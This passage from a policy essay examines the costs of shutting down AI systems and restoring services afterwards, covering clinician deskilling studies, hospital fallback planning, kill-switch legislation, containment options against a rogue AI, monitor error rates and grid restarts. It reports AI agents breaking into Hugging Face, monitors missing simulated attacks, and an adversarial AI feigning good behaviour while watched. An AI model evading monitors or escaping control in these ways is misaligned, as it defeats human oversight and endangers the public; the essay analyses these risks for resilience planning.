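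Physical fallbacks disappear in much the same way. A hospital stops printing charts because nobody reads them, and its paper forms go out of date. A power company removes a hand-operated switch that needs yearly maintenance but that nobody has used for ten years. Each decision saves money, and nobody notices the loss until the main system fails.

It is less certain whether the remaining staff also lose their skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done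 without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true effect could be small or very large. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

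The study did not randomly assign which doctors used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload. The study counted 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more growths whether or not they had used AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The doctors may have mainly missed less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas are rare enough that a study of this size could miss a real change.

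A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise was not statistically significant and almost vanished once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

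Several differences could explain the conflict. The Norwegian count leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The AI made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may not have come to rely on it. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone.

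That would only partly reassure a hospital suddenly ordered to shut down its AI, because a temporary loss of skill would do its harm at the start, when the hospital was also short of staff and working from paper. The Polish doctors' days without AI are closer to the first week of such a shutdown, when doctors are still used to working with AI. The Norwegian results are averaged over the months after the AI was removed, when doctors could have readjusted.

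Some doctors question whether "skill loss" is the right description. In a reply to the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting hidden folds of the bowel more thoroughly. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs without AI. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. In the same exchange, Budzyń and colleagues agreed that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for proper trials. A continuity plan needs those separate records whichever explanation is right, because a doctor whose attention has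 moved elsewhere still finds fewer growths when the AI is off.

Randomised experiments on other tasks give stronger evidence of causation, but they cover much briefer use of AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some volunteers an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In their first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. The gap was partly due to the researchers excluding anyone who solved too few of the early problems, a test that weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, the researchers tested everyone before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

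The damage was concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. They solved 65%, while people who asked only for hints solved 76%, about as many as those with no AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in a logic-puzzle experiment that participants who requested more help also did worse once it was gone.

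Other results are more mixed. In a board-game experiment, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help gave players no reliable advantage or disadvantage in later games without it, but players who had received help rated their own success more highly than the others did. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better later performance among trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI, though it studied only six doctors. The evidence suggests that AI can weaken unaided performance and that the effect depends heavily on how people use it, but how the effect builds up over years seems to be unknown. The board-game result also suggests that planners shouldn't rely on staff to judge how well they would cope without AI.

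Office work may be harder to protect than it looks. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, to spend four working days without language models. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing, and underestimated how long the work would take. Some were reluctant to ask colleagues for help, although a few found colleagues more helpful than the AI. One participant would have refused to join during a week when she had a programming assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Volunteers could choose a convenient week, so the study probably understates the effect of an unexpected shutdown.

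### A hospital pharmacy without its AI

The imaginary hospital's pharmacy shows how lost staff and lost practice combine. The figures are illustrative. Doctors send the pharmacy 1,200 drug orders a day, and each must be checked for wrong doses, allergies and dangerous combinations. Before the hospital had AI, ten pharmacists did this. Each took three minutes per order, which filled the six hours a day they had for checking. Now an AI system clears 90% of the orders and passes the hardest 10% to four pharmacists, who spend nine minutes on each of those.

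When the AI is off, those four have to check every order. Each one takes them four minutes, because they are out of practice with simple cases and have to look up combinations in a reference book.

| Situation | Pharmacists on duty | Orders they must check | Minutes per check | Orders the pharmacy can handle per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | All | 3 | 1,200 |
| With AI | 4 | One in ten | 9 | 1,600 |
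| AI off, normal staff | 4 | All | 4 | 360 |
| AI off, two reserves added | 6 | All | 4 | 540 |

The pharmacy goes from having spare capacity to handling 30% of the orders doctors place. The fallback plan sorts orders by urgency, because otherwise an antibiotic for a blood infection might wait behind 300 changes of vitamin tablet. Suppose 500 orders a day cannot wait. Wards keep using drugs that a pharmacist has already approved, and doctors postpone non-urgent changes. The four pharmacists are still 140 orders a day short. Two hours' overtime each would add only 120, and they could not keep it up for long. Two retired pharmacists on call would add 180 and close the gap.

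That arrangement works only for a limited time, because postponed orders become urgent. If, from the fourth day, another 200 orders a day can no longer wait, the pharmacy must handle 700 a day, which takes eight pharmacists. With six, its fallback mode lasts three days. The hospital might normally borrow two pharmacists from neighbouring hospitals, but in a nationwide shutdown those hospitals would be short of staff too.

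Backup records and procedures matter as much as staff. Pharmacists need to know what each patient is already taking, so the hospital has to print its drug charts every few hours or keep copies on a computer that works without the network. Someone must carry orders between the wards and the pharmacy. Staff also need a way to reorder stock by telephone, and the wholesaler needs someone to take the calls.

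Much of this plan depends on the guess that each order takes four minutes. If it takes seven, six pharmacists can handle only about 310 orders a day, far fewer than the 500 that cannot wait. The hospital can measure the real time by switching off the AI for an ordinary morning, with extra staff on hand in case the queue grows too long. Doing this every month would give the pharmacists practice and reveal missing forms and forgotten passwords. When Amazon's systems failed in 2017, recovery took more than four hours because nobody had fully restarted the affected systems in years.

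### Paying for capacity that stands idle

A manager looking at the pharmacy's accounts will see two retired pharmacists who are paid to wait. Whether that is wasteful depends on how often the hospital needs them and what would happen without them. Suppose the retainers, practice days and printing cost £50,000 a year, and a three-day shutdown without a fallback would cost the hospital £1.5 million in cancelled operations and transferred patients. The fallback pays for itself if such shutdowns come more often than once in 30 years. Suppose instead that the hospital employed enough people to put six extra pharmacists on duty every day, at £600,000 a year. That would pay for itself only if shutdowns came more often than once in two and a half years. (These figures too are illustrative, and they leave out deaths, which would strengthen the case for both.)

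Even at four minutes an order, the larger team of ten pharmacists could check 900 orders a day, enough for the 700 that are urgent from the fourth day. In normal times they would also do other work, such as visiting patients on the wards, so counting their whole salary would overstate the cost of the backup. But few hospitals could pay for this everywhere, and a reserve that covers three days is much better than none.

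Nobody can estimate the chance of a nationwide AI shutdown with much confidence, but more ordinary failures are easier to predict. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, because companies are adding fast, unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. If he is right, hospitals will use their fallbacks fairly often for local failures, which may justify most of the cost of maintaining them. A reserve sized for local failures could still be too small for a national one, since hospitals may be relying on help from elsewhere.

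The hospital's own accounts also leave out some of the harm. If a drug wholesaler loses its AI for a week, it loses a week's sales, but patients at the hospitals it supplies may die. Noam argues that technology companies which don't have to pay for such knock-on damage will spend too little on preventing it, and he doubts that insurers will take on a risk that nobody can measure. The same applies to the wholesaler. This is a strong argument for rules like the FCA's, which require firms to plan for harm to their customers as well as their own losses. A regulator could go further and require essential suppliers to show each year how long they can deliver with their AI switched off. The hospital could then use the wholesaler's result to decide how much insulin to stock.

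## The cost of stopping AI systems and networks

A hospital with enough insulin in stock can manage while its wholesaler works without AI. It would be in much worse trouble if the government shut down the networks that carry the hospital's orders, or the electricity that runs its ventilators, to stop an AI system. An AI system needs computers, connections and power, which it usually shares with people, so containing it can itself be a disaster.

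According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the usual reply to worries about AI, that someone can switch it off, assumes that people can spot the dangerous activity in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and interrupt it without creating "an even greater hazard". Engineers can often do all of this for a chatbot running in its developer's own data centre. But the more machines a shutdown has to cover, the more likely it is to stop something people need.

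Whoever orders a shutdown may not know what it will stop. In a June 2026 debate on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the British MP Victoria Collins said that about 55% of central government organisations had more than 60% of their computing in the cloud, most of it with two American companies. Another MP, Chi Onwurah, had spent seven years asking how much the government depended on Amazon and Microsoft, and complained that nobody tracks this dependence. A minister who closed one company's data centres might find out which public services used them only when those services failed.

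### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. He orders them by how much he expects cutting each one off would harm people, from least to most. He then sorts containment into three classes.

Class 0 covers action within a single facility, such as isolating a server or shutting down one developer's model. Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, for example by closing cloud regions, dividing up a national network or disabling robots. The nine o'clock order to the imaginary hospital would probably be Class 1, because it reaches many organisations at once. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. Gruetzemacher expects it to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve it for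 cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future.

The boundaries between the classes are vague, as he admits, and the steps between them are uneven. An incident too big to contain by closing one data centre would probably involve many agents or copies, so he doubts that closing two or three would be enough. The response could therefore jump from one building to a whole country. A hospital that expects containment to tighten gradually may not get the warning it has planned for.

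### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher models the automatic circuit breakers that would stop an accident on those used in stock exchanges and nuclear reactors. During most of the trading day, a 7% fall in America's S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, without anyone having to decide whether the fall is justified. A reactor likewise shuts down automatically when its readings leave the safe range.

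A stock exchange needs little attention after trading halts, but a nuclear reactor needs cooling long after it shuts down. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. Stopping hospital AI is more like shutting down a reactor than halting trading, because patients keep arriving after the software stops. An automatic cut-off is therefore safe in a hospital only if there is a working fallback.

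One of Gruetzemacher's design rules is that a broken circuit breaker should disconnect the AI rather than leave it running. This is sensible for a trading program, but for software that controls oxygen pressure, the safe default is to hand control to a simpler device or a person, and someone must install the device or train the person in advance.

Gruetzemacher recommends responding to an adversary with escalation, a planned series of increasingly severe measures authorised at progressively higher levels. He borrows the idea from Cold War nuclear strategy. Unlike a trading halt, these measures do not end automatically.

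He generally opposes automatic triggers for Class 2, since a false alarm could cut off power to a whole country. But he thinks a trigger with an extreme threshold may be useful when leaders might no longer be able to give the order. Otherwise, Class 2 needs approval from the highest political authority and very confident verification, which he concedes may be hard to get quickly.

OpenAI has combined automatic detection with human judgement since its agents broke into Hugging Face. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team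 more than a day before the breach, although an incident is easier to catch after it has been studied.

Pausing by default makes sense for a company's own agents, because the company loses perhaps a few hours' work if the pause turns out to be unnecessary, but the same default would be reckless for a power grid.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down a powerful AI system. The company would carry out the order itself, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, so the government could not shut a system down directly. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to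 the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test.

When writing the rules for companies, the secretary would have to consider moving services to a backup or an earlier version of the AI, and "the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure". But an emergency order would only have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill does not explicitly require the secretary to weigh the harm the order itself would do.

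### Stopping an AI system everywhere at once

Laws like this one assume that the AI runs on a company's machines. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers what the United States could do about an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. It evaluates three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

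The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons exploded in space, which can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strongly affecting a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, perhaps including equipment in the targeted data centres, and nobody could know the real effect without trying it. The pulse might well disable the power grid, which people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. He concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that something less destructive, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, would be better for specific targets.

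Shutting down the global internet would be less violent but hard to do. The internet has many alternative routes by design and few central points to switch off. Vermeer thinks interfering with the systems that direct traffic might work for a time, but it would require control over many organisations, some of them abroad, and might hinder people more than it hindered a capable AI. Physically disconnecting the main exchanges would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites and would probably only slow traffic. A shutdown would also disrupt payments, public safety and the control of infrastructure. The AI would still be in place, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

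The last option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. One kind of program would compete with it for computing power, and another would find and delete it. This option would do the least direct damage, and Vermeer considers it relatively more likely to work than the other two, but it remains highly speculative. These programs might need so much independence to succeed that people would lose control of them too. Their main advantage is that their owners could give them whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to gather computing power wherever it could.

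Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, starting with specialised AI, then restricting the internet, and using a pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the specialised AI also needs data centres and networks. Gruetzemacher would use specialised AI later, to remove an AI system that other measures had already contained, because it doesn't immediately cut off anything that system depends on.

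None of the three looks reliable, and Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most. But his pessimism applies to hurried, global action by one country. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a single data centre, and he thinks plans agreed in advance could let many countries take such measures together.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Leaders deciding whether to order a shutdown have to weigh its certain cost against a catastrophe that may not happen. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if they do nothing, L the loss that a successful shutdown would avoid, C the cost of the shutdown, and e the probability that it works.

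If they do nothing, the expected loss is pL. If they order the shutdown, they pay C for certain, and the catastrophe still happens if it was coming and the shutdown fails. The expected loss is then C + p(1 − e)L. The shutdown is better when

C + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

Suppose that L is 1,000 and C is 100, in any unit of harm, and that e is 0.5. The threshold is then 100/(0.5 × 1,000), or 20%. The table shows how the threshold changes. All the numbers are illustrative.

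| Situation | C | e | Shut down if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Resilience halves the cost | 50 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Delay halves the chance of success | 100 | 0.25 | 40% |
| The same AI keeps running abroad | 100 | 0.05 | 200%, so never |

The second row supports what Gruetzemacher calls resilience to containment measures, which means preparing society for the harm its own response would cause. His priorities include food supplies, medicines and backup power. With such preparation, leaders can reasonably order a shutdown on weaker evidence. Circuit breakers trip automatically, so preparation limits the damage but doesn't affect whether they trip.

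Preparation lowers the threshold only if it reduces the cost of stopping (C) by a larger proportion than the loss from the catastrophe (L). If backup power and paper records would halve both, the threshold stays at 20%, but society still loses less in either case.

C also depends on how long the shutdown lasts, which leaders may not know when they order it. The hospital pharmacy's fallback mode lasted three days. C might be 50 for a two-day shutdown and 500 for a two-week one, and at 500 the threshold reaches 100%. Leaders who expect a shutdown against an adversary to be short may badly underestimate C.

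The third row covers delay, which matters because containment can get harder with time. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow window in which an AI system has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. In the table, leaders who wait for better evidence need to be 40% sure that the threat is real, instead of 20%. Waiting could still be right if a few hours would settle the question.

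The last row reflects an argument the British government made in September 2026, when it rejected an emergency kill switch. As Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarises it, blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. The argument is good when the danger comes from abroad, but much weaker when the AI attacking a British hospital runs in a British data centre, because closing that data centre might well stop the attack.

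The rule also shows why escalating in steps makes sense. Suppose that isolating one data centre costs 1 and has a 10% chance of working. It is worth doing if p is above 1%. Going on to a national shutdown costs 99 more and raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, so it is worth doing only if p is above 99/400, or about 25%. Having the cheaper option therefore raises the threshold for a national shutdown from 20% to about 25%. This comparison assumes that leaders have time to try isolation first without making the shutdown less likely to work.

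Gruetzemacher proposes a simpler threshold, which allows a class of containment once an incident has done about as much damage as the containment would do. This keeps the response in proportion, but past damage is a poor guide to whether a shutdown is still worthwhile. There is no reason to shut down an AI system that has already stopped for good, however much damage it did, but there is a very strong reason if the system is about to take over the power grid, even if it has done no damage yet.

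### False alarms and missed attacks

If leaders ordered ten shutdowns, each with p exactly at the 20% threshold, about eight would be false alarms. Of the other two, one would fail and one would prevent the catastrophe. The ten shutdowns would cost 1,000 in total and save 1,000, so the policy would break even. But few governments would survive eight unnecessary national shutdowns, and the public would probably stop complying long before the tenth.

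An alarm from a fairly accurate monitor may not reach the threshold. Suppose a real loss of control is under way on one day in 1,000, and the monitor raises an alarm on 80% of those days and on 1% of all other days. Over 100,000 days it would raise 80 true alarms and 999 false ones, so the chance that any one alarm is real is about 7%. That is too low to justify the national shutdown, even if resilience has halved its cost, but high enough to justify isolating a data centre while someone checks.

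If a second monitor with the same error rates also raises the alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to about 86%. Monitors built on the same AI model can fail from a common cause, so the second check should come from a different source, such as an engineer who inspects the machines.

Monitors also miss attacks. Axios describes a test, from Anthropic's report on the risks of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in which monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. It caught eight every time and missed 20 every time. This suggests that it had blind spots that repeated checks did not fix. If each check had had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, monitoring would almost certainly have caught nearly all 40 at least once.

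The decision rule doesn't help with an attack that nobody has noticed. If people detected only half of all attacks, even a perfect shutdown mechanism could stop no more than that half. A lack of alarms is also weak evidence that there is no attack. If the chance of an attack were 2% and the monitor missed half of all attacks, a day without alarms would lower that chance only to about 1%.

### A loss without limit

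Some people would put no upper limit on L, because human extinction or permanent disempowerment would also take away everything that future generations might have had. As L grows, C/(eL) approaches zero, so the rule would justify a shutdown at any finite cost on the slightest suspicion. It would also rule out ever turning the power back on, since some small chance of catastrophe would always remain.

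This result depends on treating the cost of the shutdown as limited, and a drastic shutdown could bring about a catastrophe of its own. Let q be the chance that it does so, with a loss as large as L, and let c be its ordinary cost. Ignoring the small chance that both catastrophes happen, C becomes c + qL, and the threshold becomes

(c + qL)/(eL) = c/(eL) + q/e.

However large L gets, the threshold never falls below q/e. If a shutdown has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of preventing one, leaders should order it only if p is above 2%. For an electromagnetic pulse, q would include the risk of nuclear war. If q were 20% and e were 10%, the pulse would do more harm than good even if catastrophe were otherwise certain. (These figures are also illustrative.)

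Leaders who fear an unlimited loss therefore still have to judge which catastrophe is more likely. That judgement will often depend on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well, so a modest error in q could reverse the decision. Leaders would do better to prepare shutdowns that are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, such as closing data centres that share no power supply with a hospital.

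### Who gives the order and who pays

The rule assumes that decision-makers weigh everyone's losses equally, but a company has reasons to wait too long. Suppose a shutdown would cost it 20 in lost sales, while a catastrophe would cost it only 30 because it would go bankrupt and others would bear the remaining losses. If the shutdown had a 50% chance of success, the company's private threshold would be 20/15, or 133%, so it would never act on these grounds alone.

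The AI Kill Switch Act is meant to correct this with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the AI system, or about $1.4 million a day. The fine would be a strong incentive for the smallest of these companies, but a much weaker one for a company that earned a hundred times as much.

Officials might order a shutdown too readily or too reluctantly. A minister who ignored four fifths of the public's losses would count C as 20 instead of 100, and might order a shutdown when p was only 4%. Another might refuse at 50%, because voters would see the cancelled operations but not the catastrophe the shutdown prevented. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to manage to use such a power in time, and more likely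 to misuse it. His argument supports outside checks on the power, but leaving the decision to companies would bring back the problem of private thresholds.

Having to pay compensation could make whoever orders a shutdown take more account of the losses it causes. The American bill requires companies to notify users where practicable but has no provision for compensating them. In Britain, a proposed clause in the June debate would have let ministers seek "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres and the AI systems in them. It required a report to Parliament within seven days and allowed the High Court to order compensation if officials stepped in to enforce the rules. The clause gave the operator or provider the right to apply for compensation, but mentioned no such right for a hospital that had lost its AI. The government resisted a later kill-switch amendment to the same bill, saying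 "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

People in other countries have even less say. Onwurah reminded the Commons that the American government had recently withdrawn foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. An American shutdown order could similarly affect a hospital in Manchester. Its patients can't vote in the United States, and the secretary would probably not count them when estimating C.

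Even in America, a mistaken order could harm a hospital before anyone reviewed it. Under the bill, the AI company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary then has five days to answer, while the order stays in force. If the company asked on the first day and the secretary took all five days, the hospital pharmacy's three-day fallback would run out well before the answer came.

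## Restoring services after a shutdown or collapse

Ending a shutdown takes much longer than ordering one. After the government lifts its nine o'clock order, the imaginary hospital still can't use its pharmacy software if the company that runs the software has no power, or restock its drugs if nobody can reach the wholesaler. Restoration follows a rough sequence. First, investigators confirm that whatever caused the shutdown has stopped. Then engineers restart the power and restore communications, technicians rebuild computers from copies they trust, and suppliers begin delivering again. Finally, the hospital's own managers and doctors resume making the decisions that emergency officials or automatic systems made during the crisis.

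The steps overlap, because engineers need telephones to restart a grid and telephones need electricity. But skipping a step can undo the later ones. A hospital that rebuilds its computers before anyone has removed the cause of the failure may have to rebuild them again.

### Confirming that the cause has stopped

After an accident, engineers can often reproduce the fault, fix it and watch the system run normally. Verifying that an adversary is gone, which Gruetzemacher makes the condition for lifting containment, is much harder. While every computer that might run the AI is off, the AI does nothing, so a quiet week doesn't show whether people have removed it or only interrupted it. Engineers could learn more by turning on a few isolated machines and watching them. That works well for a fault, which will probably recur under the same conditions, but an adversarial AI might behave well for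 as long as it expected people to be watching.

Technicians' work on the machines is better evidence than the AI's behavior. They can erase a computer and reinstall everything from a source they trust, or replace the computer. Gruetzemacher thinks replacing the networks and computers would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. A less drastic option is to lift the measures separately, for example by restoring power while leaving the networks disconnected. The hospital would get back its lights, pumps and ventilators but keep using paper charts. This is much easier to endure than a blackout, so investigators would have more time to check.

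Another day of checking before a restart is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from a relapse by more than the harm the delay causes. As an illustration, if a relapse would cause 1,000 units of harm and a day's delay causes 5, the day's checking has to lower the chance of a relapse by more than half a percentage point. Each day of delay also does more harm as stocks run out, so leaders will probably have to restart while some risk remains.

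### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most large power stations need electricity to run the pumps, fans and control systems that start them. After a total blackout, this electricity can come from a neighbouring grid that still works. Otherwise, engineers need a black start, which begins with a station that can start without outside power. This is often a hydroelectric plant, which needs only a battery or a small diesel generator to open its water gates.

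The first station sends power along a line to a larger station, which uses it to start. Operators then connect customers in small blocks. If they connect too many at once, the generators slow down, and if they connect too few, the generators speed up. Either can trip the safety equipment and black out the area again. Operators build several small areas that run on their own, called islands, then bring their alternating currents into step and join them.

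Spain and Portugal had to restore power after their grids collapsed on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, describes it as the continent's most severe blackout in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts found many interacting causes. Voltage rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection raised the voltage further.

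Most of the times below come from the preliminary chronology by ENTSO-E (2025). The number of islands comes from Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), and the last entry from Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator. All times are local time in Spain.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both grids collapse |
| 12:44 | A first line from France carries power into Spain |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco follows |
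| By 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin black starts |
| 15:30 | Spain has eight islands running |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start stations succeed, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | A first line from Spain carries power into Portugal |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | Spain is meeting 99.95% of demand |

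Spain received outside help within 11 minutes, while Portugal waited six hours for any, and its own power stations took more than three and a half hours to start. Portugal still finished restoring power first, but it had far less to restore, because it had lost 5,900 megawatts of demand compared with about 25,600 in Spain.

Black starts also failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other parts of Spain, and operators had to bring power in from neighbouring regions. Power Magazine lists the panel's reasons for the delays. Some black-start units were difficult to start. Voice links failed at local distribution companies and power stations, although the national grid operators' links kept working. Islands were hard to keep stable because operators could not monitor or control many of the solar and wind generators.

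The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years. It also wanted grid operators and key power stations to have voice links that work for 24 hours without outside power and don't depend on public telephone networks. European rules already required 24 hours of backup power for such links, so regulators need to check that companies comply.

The recovery was very good by the standards of large blackouts. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that people considered it a masterstroke. But conditions were favourable: France and Morocco could supply power, the grid was largely undamaged, and nobody was trying to stop the engineers. If many countries cut their power together to contain an AI system, each would have to restart its grid on its own, as Portugal did that afternoon, but without the line from Spain that Portugal regained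 at 18:36. However, a planned shutdown would give operators time to charge batteries, staff the black-start stations, and perhaps keep a few isolated parts of the grid running around hospitals.

### Services that need each other

The failed voice links are part of a loop, because repair crews need communications to restore power and communications need power to work. Batteries in Portuguese mobile base stations last two to eight hours, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*, but the national grid took almost twelve hours to come back.

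In *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, Kehoe (2025) tracked the outage using signal data from people's phones. Demand for mobile service surged when home internet connections failed, so companies saved their batteries by switching off 5G equipment, which uses a lot of power. At the worst point, more than a third of Portuguese users had no service. The share was just over 16% at MEO, which had large and widespread battery reserves, but almost 70% at Vodafone and over 90% at DIGI. DIGI's customers were cut off for more than a day, so its problems probably went beyond the batteries at its masts.

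Generators extend the time available, but someone has to bring them fuel. After the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye, base-station generators could run for three to four hours, and bad weather and difficult terrain often delayed fuel deliveries. For some operators, half the base stations were still out of action on the second and third days, according to *Enhancing Resiliency of Integrated Space-Air-Ground-Sea Networks with Renewable Energies* (2024). In a wider collapse, the fuel depot may also need electricity to run its pumps and a telephone to learn who needs fuel.

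The internet has a similar problem. Data centres in Spain and Portugal kept running on backup power, but Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARC* that traffic fell by 33 to 70% at four major exchanges, where networks pass traffic to each other. The industry standard requires a data centre to store 12 hours of fuel, and parts of Spain had no grid power for 16 hours. A centre there with only the required fuel and no deliveries would have lost power four hours before the grid returned.

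Spare internet routes help less during a power cut than a map of the internet would suggest. Shreedhar and colleagues disconnected test sites on the real internet and found that most traffic moved to nearby sites, which in Europe often share the same power grid. When they simulated a blackout of four metropolitan areas, between 7 and 40% of the monitored addresses in each area switched first to a site in another blacked-out area.

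To break a loop, one of the services needs enough stored energy to outlast the restart of the other. Suppose that crews can restart a grid in 12 hours if they can talk to one another, and in 30 hours if they have to drive messages around. With eight-hour batteries in the telephone network, they finish two thirds of the work before the telephones fail. The last third then takes 10 hours instead of four, so the blackout lasts 18 hours. Four more hours of battery would have shortened it by six. (The figures are illustrative.)

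### Rebuilding computers from trusted copies

When the power and telephones are back, technicians can start restoring computers. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild almost all of its computers after the NotPetya malware attack of 27 June 2017. The malware spread through an update to Ukrainian tax software and reached companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom did not bring the data back.

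Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that store the list of who may use what on a network. Each copied its data to the others, so any one could replace another. NotPetya wiped them all at once, except for one in Ghana, which happened to be offline because of a power cut. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) recounts that the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried it to Britain by plane. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, while staff kept about 80% of its shipping volume moving by hand. The attack cost Maersk up to $300 million.

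The controllers were good protection against the failure of any one machine, but because they were all connected, a single cause could disable all of them. One deliberately disconnected copy would have been more useful than most of the other 149.

Maersk also had advantages that a hospital might lack after a loss of control. It could buy computers and hire experts from companies that were working normally. Because NotPetya destroyed data almost immediately, a copy from just before the attack was usable. An intruder with weeks of access may have changed the copies too.

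Suppose the hospital's investigators think an AI system got into its records between 10 and 40 days ago. Yesterday's backup may contain whatever the AI changed. A backup from 41 days ago should be free of those changes, but it lacks the last 41 days of prescriptions, so using it could kill patients.

The hospital can partly avoid this choice by treating programs and records separately. It reinstalls the programs from the supplier's original copies and brings in the recent records only as data, after pharmacists have compared them with printed drug charts. If the pharmacists check 300 records at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all records are wrong. That is reassuring about random damage, but an adversary might need to change only a few doses, so the pharmacists should check every record for the most dangerous drugs, such as insulin.

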